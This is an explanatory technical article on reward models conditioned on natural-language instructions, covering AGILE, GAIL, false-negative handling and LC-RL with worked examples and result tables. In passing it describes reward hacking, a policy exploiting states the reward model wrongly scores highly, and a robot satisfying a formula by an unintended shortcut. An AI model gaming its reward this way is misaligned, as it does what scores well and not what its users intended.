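# Reward Models Conditioned on Natural-Language Instructions

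## Why agents that follow instructions need a learned reward

A reward model conditioned on natural-language instructions is a learned function that takes an instruction and a record of an agent's behaviour, and returns a score for how well the behaviour carries out the instruction. The record may be one camera image of the final scene or a video of the whole attempt. Researchers build these models mostly to train robots, characters in simulated worlds, and programs that operate a computer. Such agents learn by trial and error, so they need a signal that distinguishes success from failure.

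This kind of trial and error is called reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard formulation. At each step, the world is in some state s and the agent chooses an action a. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on s and a, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, written π(a | s), which is the probability of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected discounted return. The return is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward that comes 100 steps later counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

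An agent in training learns its task only from numerical rewards, and training reinforces whatever behaviour earns the most. This works well in a video game, which already keeps score. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that ordering food, answering emails and running a business come with no score. Success in these tasks depends on what the user wants.

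An agent that follows instructions takes the instruction c as an additional input, so its policy becomes π(a | s, c) and its reward becomes r(s, c). The same state can earn different rewards under different instructions. For example, a mug on the tray is worth 1 under "put the mug on the tray" and 0 under "put the mug on the bed". Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, write Γ(c) for the set of goal states that satisfy instruction c. The ideal reward is then 1 if s belongs to Γ(c) and 0 otherwise. (This leaves out instructions about manner, such as "carry it slowly", for which the reward has to depend on the whole trajectory.) Whoever writes the reward function therefore has to specify Γ(c) for every instruction that anyone might give.

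### The interpreter problem

In a grid world where coloured blocks sit in cells, a programmer can write a program to check whether an agent has followed the instruction "put a red circle above a blue square". The program finds the red circles and blue squares and compares their positions. But the programmer must first decide what "above" means, including whether a circle counts as above a square when it is several rows higher but far off to one side. Bahdanau and colleagues, who used instructions of this kind, decided (arbitrarily, as they put it) that only the cell immediately above would count. With that definition, one short program covers all 990 instructions that can be formed from their five spatial relations and assorted blocks.

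Writing a reward function by hand for "Build an L-like shape from red blocks" is still feasible, but it takes more work because the L can be in any position and orientation, and any blue blocks are irrelevant.

A programmer could write a passable reward function for "tidy the bench" for one particular workbench, given a list of its tools and where each belongs, but nobody can write one that works for every bench. A soldering iron in its stand may be in its proper place on one bench and clutter on the next. A heap of parts may be rubbish or somebody's half-finished repair. What counts as tidy also depends on the owner. And outside a simulator, the program has no list of objects to consult, only pixels from a camera.

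The best evidence of how far hand-written checks can go with enough effort comes from *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of household chores in simulation. Lay annotators defined its 100 chores in a language based on predicate logic. One possible goal for picking up toys is, in effect, "for every toy, that toy is inside a box". The check works because the simulator tracks each object's identity and position, and properties like temperature and wetness. Even so, the definition of a chore "can differ by time, place, or person", so the benchmark supplies two definitions of each. *BEHAVIOR* also takes its chores from a survey listing more than 2,200 activities and includes only those that could be simulated indoors, which excludes anything involving other people or animals.

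The successor, *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), is ten times larger. It defines 1,000 activities using a knowledge base of tens of thousands of elements, which records, for instance, that an apple can be cooked or sliced but not switched on, and that removing rust takes sandpaper. Writing definitions by hand scales further than one might expect, but each definition belongs to a fixed activity label. A new request has no definition until somebody writes one, and the check runs only where software can read the true state of every relevant object.

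Bahdanau and colleagues concluded that rewarding an agent for following instructions requires "a full interpreter of the instruction language". The designer has to know what every valid instruction means in every state the world might reach. This is tedious for a small invented language, but ordinary English is ambiguous and often leaves things out, so the designer would have to solve language understanding before training could begin.

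*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) makes the same point with a more ordinary request, to "set a cup down near you". People can word and fulfil this request in many ways, the colour of the cup should make no difference, and "near" has no fixed radius. The team also trained agents on scripted rewards for commands like "put X next to Y". These agents did well on the scripted tasks but struggled with instructions that people came up with themselves. This result comes from one simulated playroom, but it suggests that training agents with an interpreter for part of the language makes them competent mainly within that part.

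Language models can write reward code, and *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the established approaches. It saves the programmer much of the labour, but the code still has to read state variables, which the survey notes are often unavailable in open-ended real settings. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that designing dense rewards, which score progress along the way as well as completion, usually takes privileged information that exists only in simulation.

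### Learning what to do separately from how to do it

People can usually recognise a tidy bench even if they can't define one. Instead of writing r(s, c) by hand, researchers can therefore collect examples or judgements and fit a reward model to them. Leike and colleagues stated the underlying assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. They noted that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging an answer is about as hard as giving it unless the answer comes with an explanation.

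In this proposal, the reward model learns what an instruction requires, and the policy learns how to achieve it. One could instead train a policy directly on demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the task. The main argument against this is that such a policy would transfer less well to new settings.

*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) makes the case most clearly, using the command "go to the fruit bowl". An adequate reward function only has to detect a fruit bowl in what the agent sees, so it works in any house, whereas a policy has to produce a route, which differs from house to house. The idea predates language-conditioned agents. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which reviews methods for inferring a reward from observed behaviour, credits Stuart Russell with the observation that a slight change in the environment can make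 a learned policy unusable while the reward function is still valid.

Fu and colleagues tested the claim in simulated houses that were absent from training. Using their learned reward, an exact planner with full knowledge of how the house works succeeded on 36.4% of tasks, against 8.5% for a policy trained to copy optimal behaviour. When an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm used the learned reward instead, success fell to 8.0%, or 14.9% with extra hints that themselves required knowledge of the house. So the knowledge of what to do carried over to new houses, but an agent still had to work out how to do it, and mostly failed. Bahdanau and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. When they made some blocks immovable, a frozen reward model helped the policy regain part of its lost success.

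Even when the division works, the agent has to train again in each new setting. Fu and colleagues concede that a policy-based approach may be preferable where time limits or safety concerns rule out retraining.

There is also a theoretical objection. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of methods, a reward inferred from behaviour under one set of dynamics is not guaranteed to transfer robustly to another, even if the two are nearly the same. Many different rewards explain the same behaviour, and they can lead to different behaviour once the dynamics change. The fruit bowl example is consistent with this result, because rewards can still transfer well in typical cases without a guarantee. The result also concerns rewards inferred from behaviour, whereas a model trained on labelled goal states has more direct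 evidence of what the instruction means. Even so, researchers need to measure whether transfer improves in each case.

Leike and colleagues stress a more practical benefit of separating the reward model from the policy. When an agent misbehaves, its developers can check whether the reward model scored the behaviour wrongly or the policy failed to optimise a sound score. They can also switch to a better learning algorithm without collecting the judgements again. The danger is reward hacking, in which the policy finds behaviour that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

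### Template commands and human wording

Most of the early experiments used a synthetic instruction language rather than natural-language instructions, which people word freely. Luketina and colleagues define a synthetic instruction language as one generated automatically from a simple grammar and a limited vocabulary.

A good example of a synthetic language is the one Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues built for *BabyAI* (2018), a grid world with balls, boxes, keys and doors. Its grammar has about thirty words and yields 2.48 × 10¹⁹ possible instructions, such as "open the door on your left" and "put a ball next to the blue door". A built-in verifier can check whether the agent has carried out any of these instructions. Nobody can write such a verifier for English, but it was possible for BabyAI because the people who wrote the grammar also decided what each phrase means.

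They avoided natural language because they wanted full control over the meaning of each instruction and as much data as they needed. The second reason mattered more. By their account, deep learning methods of the time needed millions of queries to a reward function, or hundreds of thousands of demonstrations. No team of annotators could write and judge instructions at that rate, but a template can generate a new command for every episode automatically.

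Template commands leave out the variety and mistakes that appear when people type their own descriptions. Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020), in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, trained an agent to find everyday objects using commands of the form "Find a X", and then asked 40 people to name the objects. The templates contained 82 distinct words, while the human descriptions contained 557, along with typing errors and some misidentified objects. Even this study used human wording only for testing, and trained the agent with template commands and hand-written reward functions.

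Fu and colleagues describe their commands as natural language, but they generated them from a preset grammar with the forms "go to X" and "move X to Y". The comparison between rewards and policies is still fair, since both received the same commands, but the result is weaker evidence about freely worded commands. Synthetic language helps the study of reward models because researchers can also write the true reward and count how often the learned one differs from it.

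### The 2018 case for conditioning rewards on language

Leike and colleagues started instead from agent alignment, the problem of getting agents to behave as their users intend. They proposed learning a reward function from user feedback and training agents on it. They suggested conditioning that function on natural language as one of several ways to make the approach scale.

People want one agent to pursue many goals in the same environment, and an instruction is a task label that a human can read. The agent also receives instructions through a separate input, which should be easier to protect than its camera feed. If the agent took orders from whatever its camera saw, anyone who could put up a sign could redirect it.

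Language was also attractive as a way for users to give feedback. It is far easier to say "make me coffee every morning at 8am" than to demonstrate it by making coffee at 8am several days in a row. If a system could translate such statements into the rigid format that a reward model trains on, users could teach it much faster.

The most ambitious hope was that a model that represents tasks through language might generalise to new cases in ways that people find easier to predict. If the training examples covered the space of natural-language paragraphs densely enough, truly unfamiliar inputs might also become very rare, though a few dozen templates cover almost none of that space. Leike and colleagues also hoped that language would make reward models easier to inspect. They warned, however, that a model's internal representations would probably not line up with short English phrases unless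 someone trained them to, and that such training could produce rationalisations. They offered these ideas as a research direction and reported no experiments on them.

The practical part of the case has held up best. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues found that by 2026 most models that score a robot's progress took the goal as language, largely because language is easy to encode and works with existing pretrained models. They also warn that language can leave out physical details that matter, especially in longer tasks. Judging is still hard even when the goal is readable. *RoboReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models in robotics, found that current vision-language models, which relate images or video to text, are far worse at assigning rewards for robot tasks than for image or text tasks.

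## Training the reward model against the agent's own behaviour

Bahdanau and colleagues trained a reward model and a policy together, with each producing training data for the other, in a method they called AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples). An expert provides images of finished tasks, and the agent provides images of what it has achieved so far. The reward model learns to distinguish the two, so nobody has to write a reward function or grade the agent's attempts.

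### One round of training

AGILE needs a dataset of instructions, each with a goal state that satisfies it. For "put a red circle above a blue square", the goal state is an image of a grid with the circle above the square. The dataset doesn't record how the blocks got there, so the expert doesn't have to move like the agent or use the same controls.

Training then repeats four steps:

1. The agent receives an instruction c and a starting layout, and acts for a fixed number of steps (30 in most of the experiments).
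2. Each state s that the agent passes through goes into a buffer together with c. The buffer holds 100,000 of these pairs, and new ones push out the oldest.
3. The reward model, or discriminator, takes a batch of pairs, half from the dataset and half from the buffer. It outputs a number D(c, s) between 0 and 1 for each pair. An update then moves the outputs towards 1 for pairs from the dataset and towards 0 for pairs from the buffer.
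4. At every step, the agent earns a reward of 1 if D(c, s) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses these rewards to update the policy.

The discriminator's update reduces a cross-entropy loss:

L = average of −log D(c, g) over the dataset + average of −log(1 − D(c, s)) over the buffer,

where g is a goal state from the dataset. Confident mistakes cost the most. An output of 0.9 costs only 0.11 if the pair came from the dataset, but 2.30 if it came from the buffer.

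Without the buffer, the reward model would train only on goal states and could bring its loss to zero by outputting 1 for everything. The buffer also contains the agent's own states, where the model's accuracy matters most. If the agent finds a state that the model wrongly rewards, it will keep going back there. That state then fills up the buffer, and the model learns to score it lower. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), which applies a similar scheme to text, keeps updating the reward model because a frozen one can't correct these errors.

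### What AGILE takes from GAIL

AGILE adapts a method called generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. GAIL trains a policy to imitate an expert without any reward from the environment. Its discriminator looks at pairs of a state and an action, and estimates the probability D(s, a) that a pair came from the agent and not from the expert. Training searches for a balance point of

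E_agent[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π),

where E is an average over the agent's or the expert's pairs, and H(π) measures how random the policy's actions are. The discriminator's updates push this expression up and the policy's updates push it down. Ho and Ermon proved that, with an ideal discriminator, the policy is minimising a distance between two distributions (the Jensen–Shannon divergence), one of the agent's state-action pairs and one of the expert's. The distance is zero only when the two match exactly.

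"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested its method, GAIL, on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid body run. On the harder tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. But each policy learned only one skill and received no instructions.

AGILE gives the instruction to both the policy and the discriminator, so one pair of networks can cover hundreds of tasks. It leaves actions out of the discriminator's input, because the reward should depend on what the agent achieved and not on how it moved. It also turns the discriminator's output into a reward of 0 or 1, whereas GAIL uses a logarithm of the output.

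Bahdanau and colleagues never showed that the threshold works better than a logarithm. They argued that it does in an early version of their paper, but had overlooked that a high discriminator output means "agent" in GAIL and "expert" in AGILE. They later added an appendix with the correct translation of GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D(c, s)), which they expected to work but hadn't tried.

### When successes count as failures

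A perfectly trained GAIL agent behaves so much like the expert that the discriminator does no better than chance at telling them apart. That is fine for imitation, but an AGILE reward model must still distinguish success from failure once the agent performs well.

AGILE labels every state in the buffer as a failure, so states where the agent did what the instruction required are false negatives. These are rare at first, because an untrained agent hardly ever succeeds, but they become more common as the policy improves.

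For any pair (c, s), the output that minimises the loss is p / (p + q), where p is how often the pair occurs in the dataset and q is how often it occurs in the buffer. If a fraction f of the agent's states are goal states, and they are as varied as the expert's, the best output for a goal state is 1 / (1 + f). This is 0.91 when f is 10%, but only 0.56 when f is 80%. At that point a small error can push the output below 0.5. A habit of always building in the same corner can do the same, because it makes q larger than p for those states. The agent then stops earning rewards for correct behaviour, and the policy gets worse.

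Bahdanau and colleagues' remedy is to guess which states are successes and leave them out. They rank the agent's states by the discriminator's own output, throw away the highest-scoring ones, and use only the rest as negative examples. The percentage they keep is the anticipated negative rate, ρ. Suppose the agent has visited the eight states below while following "put a red circle above a blue square" (the scores are invented), and ρ is 25%:

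| Position of the red circle | Output | Used as a negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately above the square, left side of the grid | 0.97 | No |
| Immediately above the square, middle of the grid | 0.94 | No |
| Immediately above the square, right side of the grid | 0.91 | No |
| Immediately left of the square | 0.66 | No |
| Two cells above the square | 0.58 | No |
| Diagonally next to the square | 0.41 | No |
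| Across the grid from the square | 0.09 | Yes |
| Still in the agent's grip | 0.03 | Yes |

Only the two lowest-scoring states serve as negatives. This excludes the three real successes, but also the two near misses that the model wrongly rewards, at 0.66 and 0.58. Near misses are the most informative negatives, so a very low ρ also does harm. However, the filter can't exclude every state of a wrongly rewarded kind once that kind becomes common enough. If one such kind filled 90% of the buffer, at least three fifths of the negatives would be states of that kind, and the model would learn to reject them.

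A rate of 25% assumes that three quarters of what the agent does may be success. This can be plausible because episodes don't end when the agent reaches the goal. An agent that gets there after eight steps and stays put for the other 22 spends 73% of the episode in a goal state. Bahdanau and colleagues recommend tuning ρ for each task.

### Results on spatial relations

AGILE was tested in GridLU, a five-by-five grid where the agent can pick up and put down blocks of three shapes and three colours. The first task, GridLU-Relations, has 990 instructions, each requiring one thing to be above, below, left of, right of or in the same place as another. Sometimes one of the two is the agent.

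The programmers arbitrarily defined "above" as the cell immediately above. AGILE learned this definition only from the examples, all of which followed it, while the agents it was compared with got it from a programmed reward. If the examples had come from people who used "above" more loosely, AGILE would presumably have learned the looser meaning.

With ρ at 25%, the AGILE agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. The best agent trained on the true reward reached 99.9%, helped by an extra training task, predicting whether a reward was about to come. Without that task, the agent trained on the true reward learned more slowly than AGILE.

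The networks received each instruction as a nested expression, in effect NorthFrom(red circle, blue square), rather than as an English sentence. The main version of AGILE assembled its network to match the expression, with a module for each word, so it didn't have to learn the grammar. A second version read the expression as a plain sequence of tokens and still reached 97.5%.

AGILE needed a lot of examples for such a small language. With 8,000 goal states, about eight per instruction, it reached roughly 60%, and its best performance took about 130,000. When Bahdanau and colleagues held out a tenth of the instructions during training, the agent did as well on those as on the rest. So it had learned something more general than 990 separate tasks, although the held-out instructions were new combinations from a vocabulary of about a dozen words.

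They also tested whether the reward model was still useful after the world changed. After training, they made red squares immovable. Nearly all the instructions were still achievable, for instance by bringing the other block to the square, but success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the reward model and trained the policy further in the changed world, which raised success to 69.3%. The policy recovered a little over a third of what it had lost, without any new examples from the expert.

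With higher values of ρ, the agent learned faster at first but began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps. With ρ at 25%, it stayed stable for the full 500 million. When ρ was too high, false positives grew, while false negatives stayed below 3% of rewards. This fits poorly with the explanation above, because if the only problem were that successes lose their reward, one would expect false negatives to grow instead.

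### How much harm false negatives do

A likely reason for the mismatch is that a discriminator forced to separate nearly identical states starts to rely on irrelevant details, which makes it unreliable in both directions. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) found direct evidence of this when they used GAIL to train a simulated robot arm to lift an object. As the policy improved, the discriminator still recognised the expert demonstrations it had trained on but recognised fewer and fewer of the held-out ones, because it was memorising its training examples.

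*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia et al., 2020) measured how much false negatives hurt training in BabyAI, a grid world with a built-in verifier. It compared a version of GAIL that takes instructions with the same method after the verifier had removed the agent's successes from the negative examples. The agent never saw the verifier's reward. With about 2,000 demonstrations of commands like "go to the yellow key", removing the false negatives raised the success rate from 52.3% to 99.5%. With 125,000 demonstrations, it raised the rate only from 98.7% to 99.7%. False negatives therefore do the most harm when expert data is scarce, which is also when a learned reward would be most useful.

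There is no verifier outside a test like this. Żołna and colleagues describe AGILE's filter as a heuristic and instead create negative examples by pairing a trajectory with the wrong instruction. *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea for robots.

Xu and Denil instead stop calling the agent's states failures. They treat them as an unlabelled mixture in which some fraction η are successes. Let R_u be the average loss from labelling all the agent's states as failures, and R_p the average loss from labelling the expert's states as failures. If the agent's successes look like the expert's, they contribute about ηR_p to R_u. Subtracting that leaves R_u − ηR_p, which is the part of the loss that comes from real failures. (Xu and Denil also stop this estimate from falling much below zero, because a large network could otherwise push it down by memorising.)

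On the lifting task, this brought the policy close to the expert's performance and well above GAIL's. On a harder stacking task, it beat GAIL by a wide margin but was not optimal. These experiments did not use instructions. Like AGILE's 1 − ρ, η is a guess. Xu and Denil tuned it by hand and kept it fixed, although they acknowledge that the true fraction rises as the policy improves.

Another option is to leave the false negatives in. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to answer questions and a second one, the judge, to distinguish its answers from reference answers. When the task is multiplying four-digit numbers, a correct answer is identical to the reference, so the judge receives the same text with both labels. As the answers improved, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50%, which is no better than guessing.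 Even so, the answering model got 94.9% of the products right, about the same as the 93.8% for a model trained with an exact checker.

The formula for the best output explains how this can work. If the answering model is right 95% of the time, the judge should give a correct answer a score of 1 / (1 + 0.95), or 0.51, and a wrong answer a score near 0. A score of 0.51 would be precarious under AGILE's threshold. But Bou and colleagues use the score itself as the reward and compare it with the scores of other answers to the same question, so right answers only need to score higher than wrong ones.

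*Right in the Right Way* (2026) goes further and trains its discriminator only on model-generated answers that pass an exact checker, labelling them all 0. These labels do no harm because the checker already tests correctness, so the discriminator only has to compare correct answers with human writing.

### Early mistakes that may have helped

During the first 20 million steps, between 20% and 50% of the rewards from AGILE's reward model were false positives, depending on ρ. Yet the agent trained on these rewards learned faster than the plain agent trained on the true reward.

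Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the reward model's mistakes acted as a curriculum. The true reward is zero until the circle is in exactly the right cell, and an untrained agent rarely gets it there by chance. A partly trained reward model might also reward the agent for leaving the circle beside the square, or two cells away. The agent would then learn to carry blocks towards each other, which is most of the task. As these near misses accumulate in the buffer, the model learns to reject them, and the agent must be more precise to keep earning rewards.

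This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by removing the early false positives to see whether learning slowed down. It does have some indirect support. The reward-prediction exercise, which is meant to help when rewards are rare, also sped up the agent trained on the true reward. This suggests that rare rewards held the plain agent back.

Bou and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained a model to convert a text notation for molecules into chemical formulas. When all of the model's attempts at a question are wrong, it learns nothing from an exact checker, because every attempt gets the same reward. The judge often gave those attempts different scores, so the model could still learn which were better. With the largest judge, accuracy reached 81.6%, compared with 67.9% for the exact checker. This benefit came from graded scores, whereas AGILE's rewards are only 0 or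 1.

Early progress can also be misleading, because success can rise temporarily even when the reward is useless. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, used a GAIL-style reward to improve a robot policy that started with a success rate of about 26%. When they replaced the reward with random noise as a control, success still peaked at 42% during training. AGILE's results are stronger evidence for its reward, since its agents ended up close to 100%.

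### Arrangements judged by hand

GridLU-Relations has a programmed reward to compare against, which AGILE is meant to make unnecessary. The second task, GridLU-Arrangements, has no programmed reward. The agent must arrange four blocks into one of nine forms, such as a square, a line or a "snake", anywhere in the grid and in any orientation. Some instructions also name one of three colours, for a total of 36 instructions.

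Bahdanau and colleagues trained on 100,000 of the about 390 million states that satisfy these instructions. They generated the examples with a program that placed each form at random, so they had to specify what a snake looks like but didn't have to write a test that recognises one. They suggest that in a real application, people could find or label images instead.

The researchers trained ten pairs of policy and reward model, and chose the pair whose policy earned the most reward from its own model. They then judged the final states of 200 episodes by eye. The agent had made the right arrangement in 58% of the episodes. It succeeded in 92% of those with only the four blocks it needed, but in 24% of those with four extra blocks of another colour.

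According to Bahdanau and colleagues, the agent in the failed episodes was usually heading for the right arrangement when the extra blocks got in its way, and it couldn't recover. That would make the policy the cause of these failures. But they had no true reward against which to check the reward model's accuracy on this task, so the 58% score measures the policy and the reward model together.

### What separated AGILE from real scenes and real language

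Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a large gap remained between their experiments and real-world tasks and language. They named two problems that would arise in a three-dimensional world seen through the agent's camera: the expert's images would show the scene from a different viewpoint, and the agent's body might appear in its own images.

Cues that reveal which images came from the agent, but not whether the task is done, would be a serious problem for a discriminator. A model that scored every image with a robot arm in it as a failure would have a very low loss and be useless as a reward. Zhu and Wang had a similar problem with an early version of their system. Its discriminator could distinguish the robot's behaviour from the expert's with 99.8% accuracy, but the robot's success rate didn't improve at all. They suspect that the discriminator was relying on features of the actions.

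Xu and Denil deliberately used differently shaped background objects in the expert's recordings and the agent's environment, so that the reward model could distinguish the two by their backgrounds. Treating the agent's states as unlabelled still worked better than treating them as failures. This is encouraging, but a few differently shaped objects are a much smaller difference than a change of camera.

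Bahdanau and colleagues took the 97.5% result as a sign that AGILE could work with natural-language instructions, because the version that achieved it didn't need to know the grammar in advance. But that version was given the same formal expressions as the main version, with the same few words in the same fixed patterns. The instructions contained no synonyms, spelling mistakes or sentences that people had made up.

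## Inferring the reward from demonstrations

AGILE learned from images of finished tasks. Researchers who have full demonstrations can instead use inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be likely. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour.

Inferring a reward from demonstrations is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) point out in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits any expert. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) give the more practical example of a person guiding a robot arm around a laptop. The person may want the arm to avoid the laptop, to stay close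 to the human nearby, or just to move in curves. An instruction like "Stay away from my laptop" resolves the ambiguity.

### Rewards written in symbols

Early systems avoided much of this ambiguity because their designers wrote down the possible rewards in advance. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) used demonstrations to learn which reward each English command meant. They reported that their model worked in new environments and on a robot whose actions differed from those used in training, so the claim that rewards transfer predates the use of neural models for this task.

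A related paper, *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* (2014), describes this kind of task model. The designer supplies templates such as "1 if object o is in room r, and 0 otherwise". For "take the yellow chair to the red room", the system has to choose that template and add the conditions that o is yellow and r is red. It does this with a statistical translation model, treating the template and conditions as a sentence in a foreign language. A standard planner then works out the actions.

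Williams, Gopalan and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*, built longer formulas from hand-written predicates for colours, sizes and four spatial relations. Their parser learned from commands paired with the state of the world before and after the task, accepting a formula if it was false before and true after. Crowd workers wrote 2,211 commands for 23 tasks. The parser reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.82 on a cleaned dataset and 0.64 with 174 vague or mistaken commands left in.

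When someone told the robot to "get to the right of the block", it moved the block instead of driving around it, as the person had expected. Moving the block was quicker and satisfied the formula, which could not express that the block should stay put. The predicates also had to read each object's type, colour and position from a symbolic state. Fu and colleagues replaced the formulas with a neural network that computes the reward from what the agent sees.

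### The maximum-entropy model

Their method, language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL), assumes that the expert usually does well but not always perfectly. Given instruction c, the probability of a trajectory τ is

p(τ | c) = exp(R(τ, c)) / Z(c),

where R(τ, c) is the total reward along the trajectory and Z(c) is the sum of exp(R) over every possible trajectory. (This simple form holds when actions have certain outcomes.) A trajectory with a total reward one point higher is e times as likely, or about 2.7 times. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, so the model has no preferences beyond the reward, which is why it has the name "maximum entropy".

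Training adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations more probable. The log-probability of a demonstration is R − log Z. Suppose the reward for being in state s goes up slightly. R then goes up in proportion to the number of times the expert visits s, and log Z goes up in proportion to the number of visits expected from an agent that follows the model's own probabilities. The gradient for r(s) is therefore

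expert's visits to s − expected visits to s under the current reward.

The expected visits come from the policy that maximizes the current reward plus a bonus for randomness, which makes the policy match the probabilities above. Learning raises the reward where the expert goes more often than this policy and lowers it where the expert goes less often, until the two sets of visits match.

### One update in a three-cell corridor

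Suppose a corridor has three cells, with a lamp in the right-hand one, and the instruction is "go to the lamp". The agent starts in the left cell and makes three moves, each to the left or right. Moving into a wall leaves it where it is. The expert moves right every time, so it visits the middle cell once and the right cell twice.

All rewards start at 0, so the eight possible sequences of moves are equally likely. Averaging over them gives the expected visits in the second row below. The step size is 1, so the first gradient is also the reward after one update.

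| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's visits | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected visits with all rewards at 0 | 1.375 | 1.125 | 0.5 |
| Gradient, and reward after one update | −1.375 | −0.125 | +1.5 |
| Expected visits under the new reward | 0.07 | 1.16 | 1.77 |
| Next gradient | −0.07 | −0.16 | +0.23 |

One update raises the probability of the expert's sequence from 12.5% to 78%. The middle cell ends up with a slightly negative reward even though the expert went through it, because an aimless agent would spend more time there than the expert did. The method thus starts to distinguish the destination from the route. It can't determine the overall level of the rewards, because adding 5 to the reward of all three cells would raise every trajectory's total by the same amount and leave the probabilities unchanged.

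LC-RL uses one network, shared by all tasks, that takes the agent's view and the instruction and outputs a reward, instead of storing a number for each cell. Each update changes the network's weights to raise its output where the gradient is positive and lower it where negative. If the lamp is at the right end of one corridor and the left end of the next, rewarding the right-hand cell fits only the first corridor's demonstrations, while rewarding any view that contains a lamp fits both.

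Training requires knowing where each move leads from each cell, because the expected visits can't be computed otherwise. For the corridor, one can list the eight sequences. For a house, Fu and colleagues used an exact planning algorithm on a complete map. After training, the network needs only a view and an instruction, so it can compute rewards in an unmapped house. Fu and colleagues compare this to training a robot in a laboratory and then using the reward elsewhere.

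### The house experiment

Fu and colleagues tested LC-RL on 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts. About half the tasks were to go to an object or room, and the rest were to carry an object somewhere. Training used 1,004 of the tasks, with ten demonstrations each. Another 236 tasks tested new combinations of objects and places in the same houses, and 173 took place in new houses.

Perception was easier than in a real house because the agent saw four small images, one in each compass direction, with every pixel labelled by the kind of thing it showed. The language was easier too, because all the commands came from templates (although the paper calls them free-form) and the network only had to pick out one or two names.

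The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. For the methods that learn a reward, an exact planner with a full map of the house computed the best behaviour under that reward.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the optimal policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| GAIL with exact planning | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| LC-RL | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
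| Regression on the true rewards | 87.0 for carrying, 85.0 for going; 86.1 overall | 74.1 | 65.7 |

AGILE scored low partly because of how it was trained. It had to use an ordinary learning algorithm, while GAIL and LC-RL had an exact planner, and it never learned the carrying tasks. The comparison between GAIL and LC-RL is fairer. They did equally well in training, but LC-RL was 8 points ahead in new houses, a difference of about 14 tasks. Fu and colleagues expected this gap because GAIL's discriminator need not correspond to the true reward.

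Regression on the true rewards is an upper bound that isn't available in practice, because it requires the rewards the method is supposed to find. A similar network trained this way reached 65.7% in new houses, about 29 points higher than when the reward was inferred from demonstrations. One common error in the learned rewards was giving the agent credit for reaching the destination while it was still holding the object. Some commands were also ambiguous, for example when a house had two beds.

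### When the agent has no map

A robot in an unfamiliar house wouldn't have the planner's map. When Fu and colleagues replaced the planner with DQN, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, success in new houses fell to the 8.0% mentioned earlier, or to 14.9% when DQN received map-based hints about how much reward lay ahead from each position.

DQN did just as badly in the training houses, at 8.0% without the hints and 12.9% with them, so the problem wasn't transfer. One cause was exploration, because an agent moving at random almost never finishes one of these tasks. Without hints, even the rewards learned by regression gave only 9.2% in new houses.

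With hints, however, the regression rewards reached 57.5%, against 14.9% for LC-RL, so LC-RL's rewards must have had a second problem. Fu and colleagues suggest it was noise, and their plots show small, meaningless bumps in the reward all over the house. These bumps don't mislead a planner, because its calculations include the large reward at the goal, but an agent that has never reached the goal has only the bumps to follow. Demonstrations do little to remove this noise, because the expert's best route is the same with or without it.

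### Do rewards transfer better than policies?

The comparison with policy cloning gave the learned reward an advantage, because the planner had a complete map of each new house while the cloned policy had to act on what it could see. Without a map or hints, the learned reward did no better than the cloned policy (8.0% against 8.5%). The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a robot would do better with a learned reward.

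The cloned policy was also a weak baseline. It succeeded on only 40.3% of its own training tasks, despite learning from the exact optimal action probabilities. Its network was nearly the same as the reward network and had no memory of earlier views. Such a network can detect a fruit bowl, but an agent looking for one in another room needs to remember where it has been. A policy with memory might have narrowed the gap.

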